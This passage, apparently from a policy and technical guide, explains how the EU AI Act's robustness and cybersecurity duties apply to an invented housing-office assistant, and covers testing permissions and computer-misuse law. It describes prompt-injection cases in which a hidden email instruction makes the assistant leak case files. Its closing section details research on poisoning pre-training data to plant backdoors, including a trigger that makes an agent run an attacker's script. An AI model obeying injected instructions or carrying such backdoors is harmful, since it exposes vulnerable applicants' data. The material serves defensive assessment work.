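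Paragraph 5 distinguishes AI-specific vulnerabilities from other weaknesses in a system without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people, and asking whether the weakness would disappear. The assistant's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email would disappear, but a case tool that opens all 6,000 files for anyone with a login would remain just as dangerous. The test is useful for deciding who should repair what, but some weaknesses depend on both the model and the rest of the system. For example, a reply tool that can write to any address does little harm until something causes the model to misuse it.

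"Model flaws" is harder to interpret, because many attacks exploit normal properties of a model that works as intended. Nolte and colleagues would count any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. That reading fits the purpose of the paragraph, but a provider cannot test for every flaw it includes.

A second difficulty is that Article 15 applies to systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring the provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results into a judgement of the whole, so a firm cannot rely on the developer's test scores alone. But the STPA exercise showed that components that pass separately can still leak a file together. Nolte and colleagues do mention dependencies between components as a problem to describe. A provider who takes the duty seriously will therefore also test complete runs, from the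 incoming email to the outgoing reply.

The role of accuracy is also unclear. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness separately, but researchers usually measure robustness as the accuracy a model loses when its inputs are altered. The result depends on which score they use. In an invented test, the housing assistant sorts 1,000 emails into those it may answer itself and those that need a caseworker. Fifty of them disclose violence at home and must go to a caseworker.

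| Score | Normal wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sorted correctly, out of 1,000 | 970 (97%) | 950 (95%) |
| Disclosures of violence sent to a caseworker, out of 50 | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) |

A firm that reports only the first row can call its product robust because the loss there is two percentage points, even though the second row shows that half the people in danger got an automatic reply. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its model look good. The technical documentation must cover accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so the office's lawyer could ask for the second row.

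Finally, the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". A lifecycle might begin at design or only when customers start to use the system. Researchers often measure consistency by variance, which is how far repeated results spread around their average. Variance alone is a poor test of security, because an assistant that obeys hidden instructions in 30% of tests every month has no variance in its monthly rate but is still insecure. The provider needs limits on both the rate and how much it varies, and a rule for when to measure again, such as whenever the model is replaced.

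The difference between the "appropriate" cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the Act and the "adequate" cybersecurity required by Article 55 matters less than it seems. English readers might conclude that model developers face a lower standard, but Nolte and colleagues found that the official French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both terms.

### When the attacker is an ordinary user

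Paragraph 5 protects a system against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase the Act does not define. It clearly covers an outsider who breaks into the software firm's servers. It is much less clear whether it covers a caseworker with a valid login who uses prompts to bypass the assistant's rules, or an applicant who hides an instruction in an email she is entitled to send.

On one reading, whether paragraph 5 applies depends on whether the person had permission to use the system. The caseworker did, so her jailbreak would fall outside it. She is also hardly a third party, because she works for the deployer. On the other reading, it depends on whether the person had permission for what they did. The office lets the caseworker ask for drafts but not change how the assistant works, and it lets applicants send messages but not direct the assistant's tools.

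The second reading fits the paragraph better. People don't need to break in to submit inputs meant to make a model err, so a test based on permission to use the system would exclude a large share of the attacks the Act lists. Recital 76, which explains the paragraph, refers to "malicious" third parties, which suggests that the person's purpose matters. Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, although they do not examine whether an authorised user can be a third party. The argument is strong for the applicant, who is an outsider in the ordinary sense, but the word "third" still counts against extending it to the caseworker.

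Even if a court took the narrow view, the software firm could not leave caseworkers out of its tests. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Article 15(4) also covers errors that come from interaction with people. The narrow view would change the standard the firm must meet and the evidence it needs. A tester can prepare for either reading by recording what outsiders achieved separately from what people with a login achieved.

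She should make a third record for harm that can occur without anyone exploiting the model. For example, a caseworker might ask for her neighbour's file, and the case tool might open it because the office gave her too much access. Making the model more resistant to jailbreaks would not prevent this.

### The Code of Practice and the missing standards

Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. Its sixth safety and security commitment gives more detail on the cybersecurity part of Article 55. A developer that signs must first set a security goal by stating which kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff. It then chooses protections that meet the goal. The Code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of the devices that hold copies,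 limiting which staff and programs can read the weights, running background checks on people with access, and having independent experts test the defences.

These measures mainly prevent theft of the weights. The Code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little. A different commitment covers jailbreaks and requires safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure. A good record on weight security is therefore weak evidence that the housing assistant will ignore an instruction in an email.

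The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It calls for each role to have people, money, information and computing power. This matters to outside testers because a report about a dangerous weakness is of little use if it reaches someone without the authority to delay a release.

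A provider gains a presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised standard, not by following the Code. Authorities then presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU then publishes in its Official Journal.

Progress on harmonised standards has been slow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management (how a provider organises its work), appeared in October 2026. The rest, including the specifications for robustness and cybersecurity,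 are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Whether testers can do without the law

This record supports the common complaint that the law is too slow and vague to guide testing. A tester who waited for the official method of measuring consistency would have been waiting since 2023, while developers replaced their models several times. In a related complaint, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the July amendments mostly provided more time.

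Article 15 doesn't give a pass mark, a number of attempts or a list of prompts, so the tester has to get these from technical research. But a pass mark written into the statute would have become outdated, since an attack that failed against every model in 2024 may work easily today. General wording allows for such changes. The law is specific about other things a tester needs to know, such as which parties have duties and which kinds of attack the provider must consider. Article 55 is also in force, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

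Engineers sometimes conclude that good technical standards would be enough on their own, and for much of the work they would be. Two laboratories that follow the same test procedure can compare results, and a firm can adopt a sound security standard without consulting a lawyer.

A standard can prohibit the assistant from sending data to unauthorised recipients, and can even specify how many messages to test it with. But in the case of the landlord's email, it cannot settle whether the landlord is authorised, because that depends on the applicant's consent and on national law. A standard also cannot oblige a developer to warn customers before changing the model, so the office needs a contract or a statute for that. Nolte and colleagues want standards to settle many of the open terms, but they also warn that standards may fall behind the technology.

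For now, the software firm should write down its interpretation of each open term, the test it chose and why. If the harmonised standard later differs, the firm will at least know which tests to repeat.

### Other laws on the same product

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected devices and installed software. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The amending regulation now includes this rule in the AI Act as well. The Cyber Resilience Act does not generally cover a service that customers only open in a browser, unless the service is part of such a product. The housing assistant may therefore be covered if the software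 firm supplies a program for office computers, but not if the firm runs everything on its own servers.

One of its requirements is hard to apply to language models. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which the law defines as weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Prompt injection is well known in the field, and nobody can remove the weakness from the model. It would be sensible to read the requirement as turning on whether an attacker can achieve anything with prompt injection in the product as sold. Under the rules from the STPA exercise, where the reply tool writes only to the address in the open file, an attacker might achieve nothing, but the manufacturer would need attack tests on the finished product to show this.

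The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and it treats software as a product even when the customer uses it over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, so an assessor has to read the act of the country concerned. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not a breach of privacy alone.

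If Ms Okafor's violent former partner sends the assistant a hidden instruction, gets her new address and injures her, she could claim against the software firm for the injury. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective, and they presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the firm owes her. A court can order the firm to disclose old test reports, which could then become evidence. The firm would be in a bad position if it had measured the weakness and done nothing, or if it had never tested for it.

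The United States has no general federal statute on the security of foundation models. NIST's catalogues and profiles are voluntary, though a customer can make them binding by contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose security is unfairly weak or whose promises about it are deceptive. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. Like Article 55, it regulates the developer, and an American housing office would learn little from it about the product it uses.

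### Is the housing office's assistant high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One is assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and granting or denying these. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, improves something a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.

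The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these exemptions narrowly. Adding a human approver doesn't make a system low-risk. Indexing and searching documents can count as preparation, but making a recommendation on a particular case cannot. Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, for example by using their data to predict their behaviour or needs, never qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are still a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July.

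The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples similar enough to the assistant for comparison. Only one of these examples used here is about housing, so the other rows apply the document's reasoning by analogy.

| What the assistant might do | Closest example in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an email to the right team | Saying which office should assess an application | Not on the list |
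| Tell a caseworker the applicant's age | A chatbot that answers factual questions | Listed, but exempt |
| Summarise medical evidence | Summaries that a case handler checks against the reports | Listed, but exempt |
| Explain how the allocation rules apply to Ms Okafor | A chatbot that gives legal answers about one person's case | High-risk |
| Put applicants in order of urgency | Evaluating applications for social housing | High-risk |

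The assistant's makers say it answers routine questions and writes drafts, which could put it in any of these rows. If Ms Okafor asks when the office received her form, the draft states a fact. If she asks whether her new diagnosis moves her up the list, the model may draft a reply that it probably does, and a hurried caseworker may accept it. The software firm would have to find out how often this happens. Suppose it tests the assistant with 200 invented questions about priority, and 30 of the drafts contain an opinion on the applicant's chances. The intended purpose depends on what the provider says about its product, so stray answers alone do not change it. But the firm has to show that the tasks are really procedural or preparatory, and those 30 drafts would make that difficult.

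It could block those answers and send the questions to a caseworker without a suggested answer, or accept the high-risk duties. Excluding high-risk uses only in the terms of use may not be enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them in all its documents. Splitting the assistant into several agents would not avoid the duties either, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

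The office can also change which duties apply to it by using the assistant differently. If the manager starts asking the assistant to rank the waiting list, a purpose the firm has excluded, the office can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act. It would then have the duties in Article 15, which an office of twelve caseworkers and a manager is unlikely to be able to meet.

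If the firm relies on the exemption, it must document its assessment before selling the product and register the system in an EU database. Article 15 then does not apply. This arrangement is weak because the exemption depends on how much a system influences decisions, while the damage from a leak depends on which files the system can open and where it can send them. An assistant that only reports dates and ages could qualify even if it can email any of 6,000 files to a stranger. Data protection law requires security for those files whether or not the exemption applies, so the office should ask for the same attack tests in both cases.

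Data protection law, national housing law and what each applicant has agreed to determine who may read a case file, which the AI Act does not cover. The office's lawyer can turn these rules into a list that software can use. In the invented office, a charity with signed authority gets the parts of the file named in that authority until it expires. If the applicant has agreed, a landlord learns whether the application is still open, but landlords never receive medical evidence. A relative gets nothing without written permission. With this list, the software firm can finish the fourth rule from the STPA exercise, which holds unusual requests for a caseworker, by showing the relevant entry beside the draft. The tester can also use the list to count her three replies to the landlord as leaks.

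## Getting access and legal permission to test

The tester who sent a hundred emails from an invented landlord was using three organisations' computers. Her messages arrived in the housing office's mailbox, passed through the software firm's wrapper and reached the developer's model. If the office's manager alone had agreed to the test, the developer could still have treated it as a breach of its terms and closed the software firm's account, which also serves other councils. Before starting, a tester needs to know how much of the system she will see and whose consent she needs.

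### What each level of access reveals

Most outside testers have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, or lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full use of the activations (the numbers that pass between layers as the model works) and the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). Testers may also see the training records or test the finished product.

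| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Jailbreaks, injected instructions and leaked training text, for the prompts tried | Backdoors with an unknown trigger, failures on untried wordings |
| Fine-tuning | How little training removes the refusals, and what abilities they hid | Whether the unaltered model would do the same in use |
| Weights | Attack strings computed from the gradients, suspicious internal patterns | Some backdoors, and what the product's tools would do |
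| Training records | Planted pages, personal data, dangerous source material | Whether the model learned from them, later tampering with the weights |
| Product in its real setting | Whether an attack gets past permissions and staff and causes a loss | The cause inside the model, flaws that this product does not expose |

A successful black-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Access to token probabilities makes rare failures easier to find. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a forbidden tool at a certain point, a tester who sees only its answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. A tester who also sees the probabilities may find the risk in one request.

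Developers can also improve black-box access by switching off the filters or providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse. Testers can then see whether a model failed to write malicious software because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

To find out whether a thief could copy the weights, an assessor has to examine the developer's servers, access rights and procedures, because none of the levels in the table would show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors read governance records and interview staff as well as study the model.

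Testers also need enough time. In less than three weeks, they mostly find obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The Code also asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and white-box access may suit a model with a large jump in abilities.

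Developers have good reasons to limit access. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out the size of a model's internal layers, which is a trade secret. Training records may contain personal data. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers can mostly deal with these risks. The demand on staff time is harder to avoid, because somebody has to run each safeguard.

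Many AI testers come from research and have little practice negotiating permission. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on traditional red teaming of computer systems. None of the AI papers reported a preliminary stage, in which traditional testers agree on the rules with the system's owner. The AI papers also didn't report scanning the surrounding software, and the traditional papers didn't report any attacks on AI components.

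### Computer-misuse law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A tester with a chatbot account is clearly authorised to enter prompts, but lawyers disagree about whether she is still authorised when she enters a jailbreak.

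Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who writes a prompt to get around a model's content restrictions is acting without authorization. He treats the restrictions as a code-based barrier and compares such a prompt to SQL injection. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this a stretch, since the user has only asked questions that the model answered.

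The second view fits the technology better. SQL injection crosses a boundary between commands and data. Language models have no such boundary, and their refusals are learned tendencies that vary with the wording of the prompt. Kilovaty concedes that courts may ask whether such a restriction is a real barrier or only a "speed bump", a distinction he takes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr.

His argument is stronger when an outsider's email makes the housing assistant reveal another applicant's file, because the outsider has no login to the case system. But Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds that the law may not cover even this attack. The attacker only sends an email, and the assistant opens only files it is allowed to open, so on a strict reading of *Van Buren* nobody exceeds their access.

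Two lawsuits that might have tested these arguments ended early. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI product, sued a competitor in February 2025 over dozens of alleged prompt injection attacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). It also alleged the use of stolen credentials, a much more familiar kind of hacking. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought the competitor. It said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled with another company soon afterwards.

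In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that Amazon had obtained to keep Perplexity's AI browser off its website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the customer who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided this on the facts before it. If other courts follow the reasoning, a tester who sends an agent to probe somebody's website may be the one legally responsible for the access.

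Under a US Justice Department policy in place since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy covers the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include studying a model's abusive answers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post by the research-policy group Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI.

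In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access and has no special defence for good-faith research. The government promised one in December 2025 and announced the reform in May 2026. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, cites people briefed on the plans who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems by accredited British nationals, of whom there are about 300. These researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. This condition would make the defence nearly useless for testing a language model, because testers have to repeat an attack to learn how often it works. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

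The invented town is in the EU, where Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise serious cases of breaking into information systems "without right". The owner can give permission, as can another party with rights in all or part of the system. The office can therefore authorise tests of its own mailbox, but not of the developer's servers.

### Terms of service and copyright law

Testing a model can breach the company's terms of service even when it is not a crime. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms at the time prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Many researchers worked on Meta's Llama 2 instead, because they could run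 its weights on their own machines without risking suspension.

Another worry was section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, but in October 2024 refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had supported an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, opposed it because, in her view, the harms that researchers described came from the platforms' control over their services, not from section 1201.

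She had a point, since a copyright exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the U.S. Copyright Office, while refusing the exemption, said common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. In the next round, now under way, the office took petitions until 24 August 2026 and issued its proposed rules on 28 October. Exemptions renewed in this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

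### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research. The developer treats such research as authorised under the CFAA, waives any terms that prohibit it and, if somebody else sues, says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect the researcher's account from suspension and provide an appeal.

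In return, the researcher tests only the agreed systems, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she stops testing, reports it and deletes her copies.

A criminal caught by a developer could misuse these promises by claiming to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what he did, which a court can check afterwards. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account bans, because a developer that sees a hundred jailbreak attempts has to decide quickly whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Brundage and colleagues support limited safe harbours but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable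 for harm.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) addresses what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security bugs, and a way to pass reports to all the organisations affected. The last proposal is important because different products can share a model, so an instruction that fools the housing assistant may also fool products from firms the tester doesn't know about.

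The usual 90-day disclosure period gives a company time to fix its product before attackers learn of the flaw. Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, so disclosure may take longer and involve more parties. They recommend treating such a weakness as a class and recording each working attack as a separate flaw, so that the developer has something specific to block.

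Some companies now make such promises. HackerOne (2026) runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In January it published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for companies to adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbor is meant to protect research on unintended behaviour and outputs as well as traditional security work. IBM (2025) makes a narrower promise, which covers testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report flaws and puts the detailed rules on its bug bounty page.

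A company can make these promises only for itself, so a developer's safe harbour does not authorise anyone to open the housing office's files, and it cannot bind a prosecutor. The developer and the tester may also disagree about what good faith means. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers them to common best practice in security research, which is less settled for language models than for websites.

### A written permission for the housing office

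Public promises leave too much open for a test that involves case files, so the tester should ask all three organisations to sign.

| Who signs | What they can permit | What they cannot permit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Jailbreaks and injected instructions sent to its hosted model | Access to the office's mailbox or files |
| Software firm | Attacks on the wrapper, system prompt and tools | Tests that break the developer's terms |
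| Housing office | Use of its mailbox, staff accounts and test files | Tests on other councils' data |

The document should cover at least the following points.

- **Systems and dates.** It names the mailbox, the copy of the assistant, the model version and the last day of testing. If the developer replaces the model, the tester asks for confirmation before she continues.
- **Attacks.** The tester may send emails from invented people, up to an hourly limit. She may not overload the service or write to real applicants.
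- **Data.** The software firm sets up a copy of the case system with invented files. If a real file appears anyway, the tester stops and tells the office the same day.
- **Terms and accounts.** The developer and the software firm waive the terms that the tests would break. The tester uses a separate account, so that a suspension does not cut off other councils.
- **Records.** The developer agrees not to train on her prompts, because a model trained on the test would make later results look better than they should.
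- **Reports.** Each party names a person who receives findings and can order repairs. The tester may publish after an agreed period, even if the results are embarrassing.
- **Accidents.** The parties agree who pays if a test causes damage, and give a telephone number that someone answers during the tests.

A large developer may refuse to sign anything for an office of twelve caseworkers. The tester can still do useful work with the other two signatures. She can write a bad tool request by hand, such as one that sends Ms Okafor's invented test file to a stranger, and feed it to the wrapper as if the model had produced it. If the wrapper blocks the request, the rule works. This test sends nothing to the developer, but it cannot show how often the model would produce such a request. To find that out, she has to test the model within the developer's published rules or rely on the developer's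 own results.

### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Commission does not need a developer's consent to evaluate a general-purpose model. Its *Article 92*, an official summary of that part of the AI Act, describes the Commission's power to evaluate these models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August.

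The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and to have all the access the provider's own employees have. It may order the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Private testers rarely get this protection, so a developer may be able to recognise their tests and prepare for them.

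The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. If it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings.

This power covers general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it to test the housing office's mailbox or the software firm's wrapper. The housing office has no right to order an evaluation. The software firm can complain about the developer under Article 89 of the Act, which gives that right to firms that build on someone else's model. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings but the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to let the firm comment before deciding to close the case. The experts have to keep business secrets confidential, so the firm might learn little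 about how the model failed.

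## Checking training data and supplied models for tampering

The software firm behind the housing office's assistant did not write the text its model learned from. Before the firm ran the product, an attacker could have poisoned the web pages that the model's developer collected or the fine-tuning examples, or altered the weights file or a tool that the firm added later. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains its trigger.

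### How planted text becomes a hidden behaviour

Developers gather most of their pre-training text with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages. An attacker can put text on a page they don't own, because many sites publish readers' comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such comments would reach a training dataset. They replaced real comments with planted text in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset.

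- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
- Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5% got past the filters for language, length and quality.

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page takes no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need roughly 6,300 comments. Moderators and login requirements would raise that number, and other developers filter differently. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims remained.

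If a planted document contains a rare string followed by certain text, the model becomes a little more likely to produce that text after the string each time it sees the document during pre-training. The rest of the dataset hardly weakens this association, because the string appears nowhere else and the model therefore never learns a different continuation.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure average behaviour on ordinary inputs. To see it, a tester would have to enter the trigger, which she does not know. If the trigger were ten random letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities.

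### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

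Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work reliably on any model with 100.

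Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens. The poison made up 0.00016% of these, or one token in about 620,000. The table compares this with what an attacker would have needed if success had depended on the poison's share of the training data. Its last row uses the earlier estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, or about 21 tokens per weight. The study did not test a model of that size.

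| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 520 billion weights (earlier estimate) | 11 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | about 230,000 |

Because attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the dataset, developers can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. A larger dataset gives attackers more places to plant text without requiring more work from them. Needing only a constant number also makes the attack harder to filter out. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the last filter, it has to stop more than 97.5% of them, however large the dataset is.

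The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked.

The study leaves many questions open. Its largest model is small by current standards, and making a model output gibberish is far simpler than making it send a file to a stranger. Souly and colleagues did not put their pre-trained models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the work, that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular page into a dataset, rather than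 by the number of documents they could write. Graf and colleagues' later estimate suggests that getting a page in is laborious but possible.

### Harmful actions take more poison

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a dangerous backdoor. They poisoned the pre-training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so they don't have to decide in advance what the agent will do.

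With 250 documents, the attack failed at all three model sizes. This is the clearest limit so far on the 2025 result, though the comparison is uneven. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues'. With 2,500 documents, which is closer to the same amount of text, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of test prompts. It is also unclear yet whether a constant number of documents is enough to cause harmful actions across model sizes. With 50,000 documents, the rates at the three sizes were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, each from a single training run, which looks more like noise than a trend.

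The attack clearly worked when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in a message the agent had to read, the largest model ran the command in at least one of 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. When the trigger was an ordinary folder path containing the word "anthropic", it did so on 92.7% of prompts, and about half of all single tries succeeded. An attacker using that kind of trigger does not need to send the victim anything, because the victim's own request contains it. On general capability tests taken after pre-training, poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5%, and the clean model of the same size averaged 58.3%.

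The most effective documents would be hard to filter out. The 92.7% came from plain prose that mentioned the rule as a fact, such as a note on a software change. Poison that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent reached only 3.2% with the folder-path trigger.

But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments. If the attack's success depends on the share of documents poisoned, a larger dataset would require even more. Somebody who controls a large source of text could reach that share more easily than a lone commenter.

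The two 2026 studies also seem to reach different conclusions about whether later training removes tampering. Graf and colleagues planted a preference, for example for Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, this raised the share of favoured answers by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the increase to less than 3 points. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived clean training and were stronger in larger models. The likely reason for the difference is that ordinary conversations include situations where a preference shows, so training on them corrects it, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. An assessor should therefore not accept later fine-tuning as evidence that a model is free of tampering.

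### Tampering further down the chain

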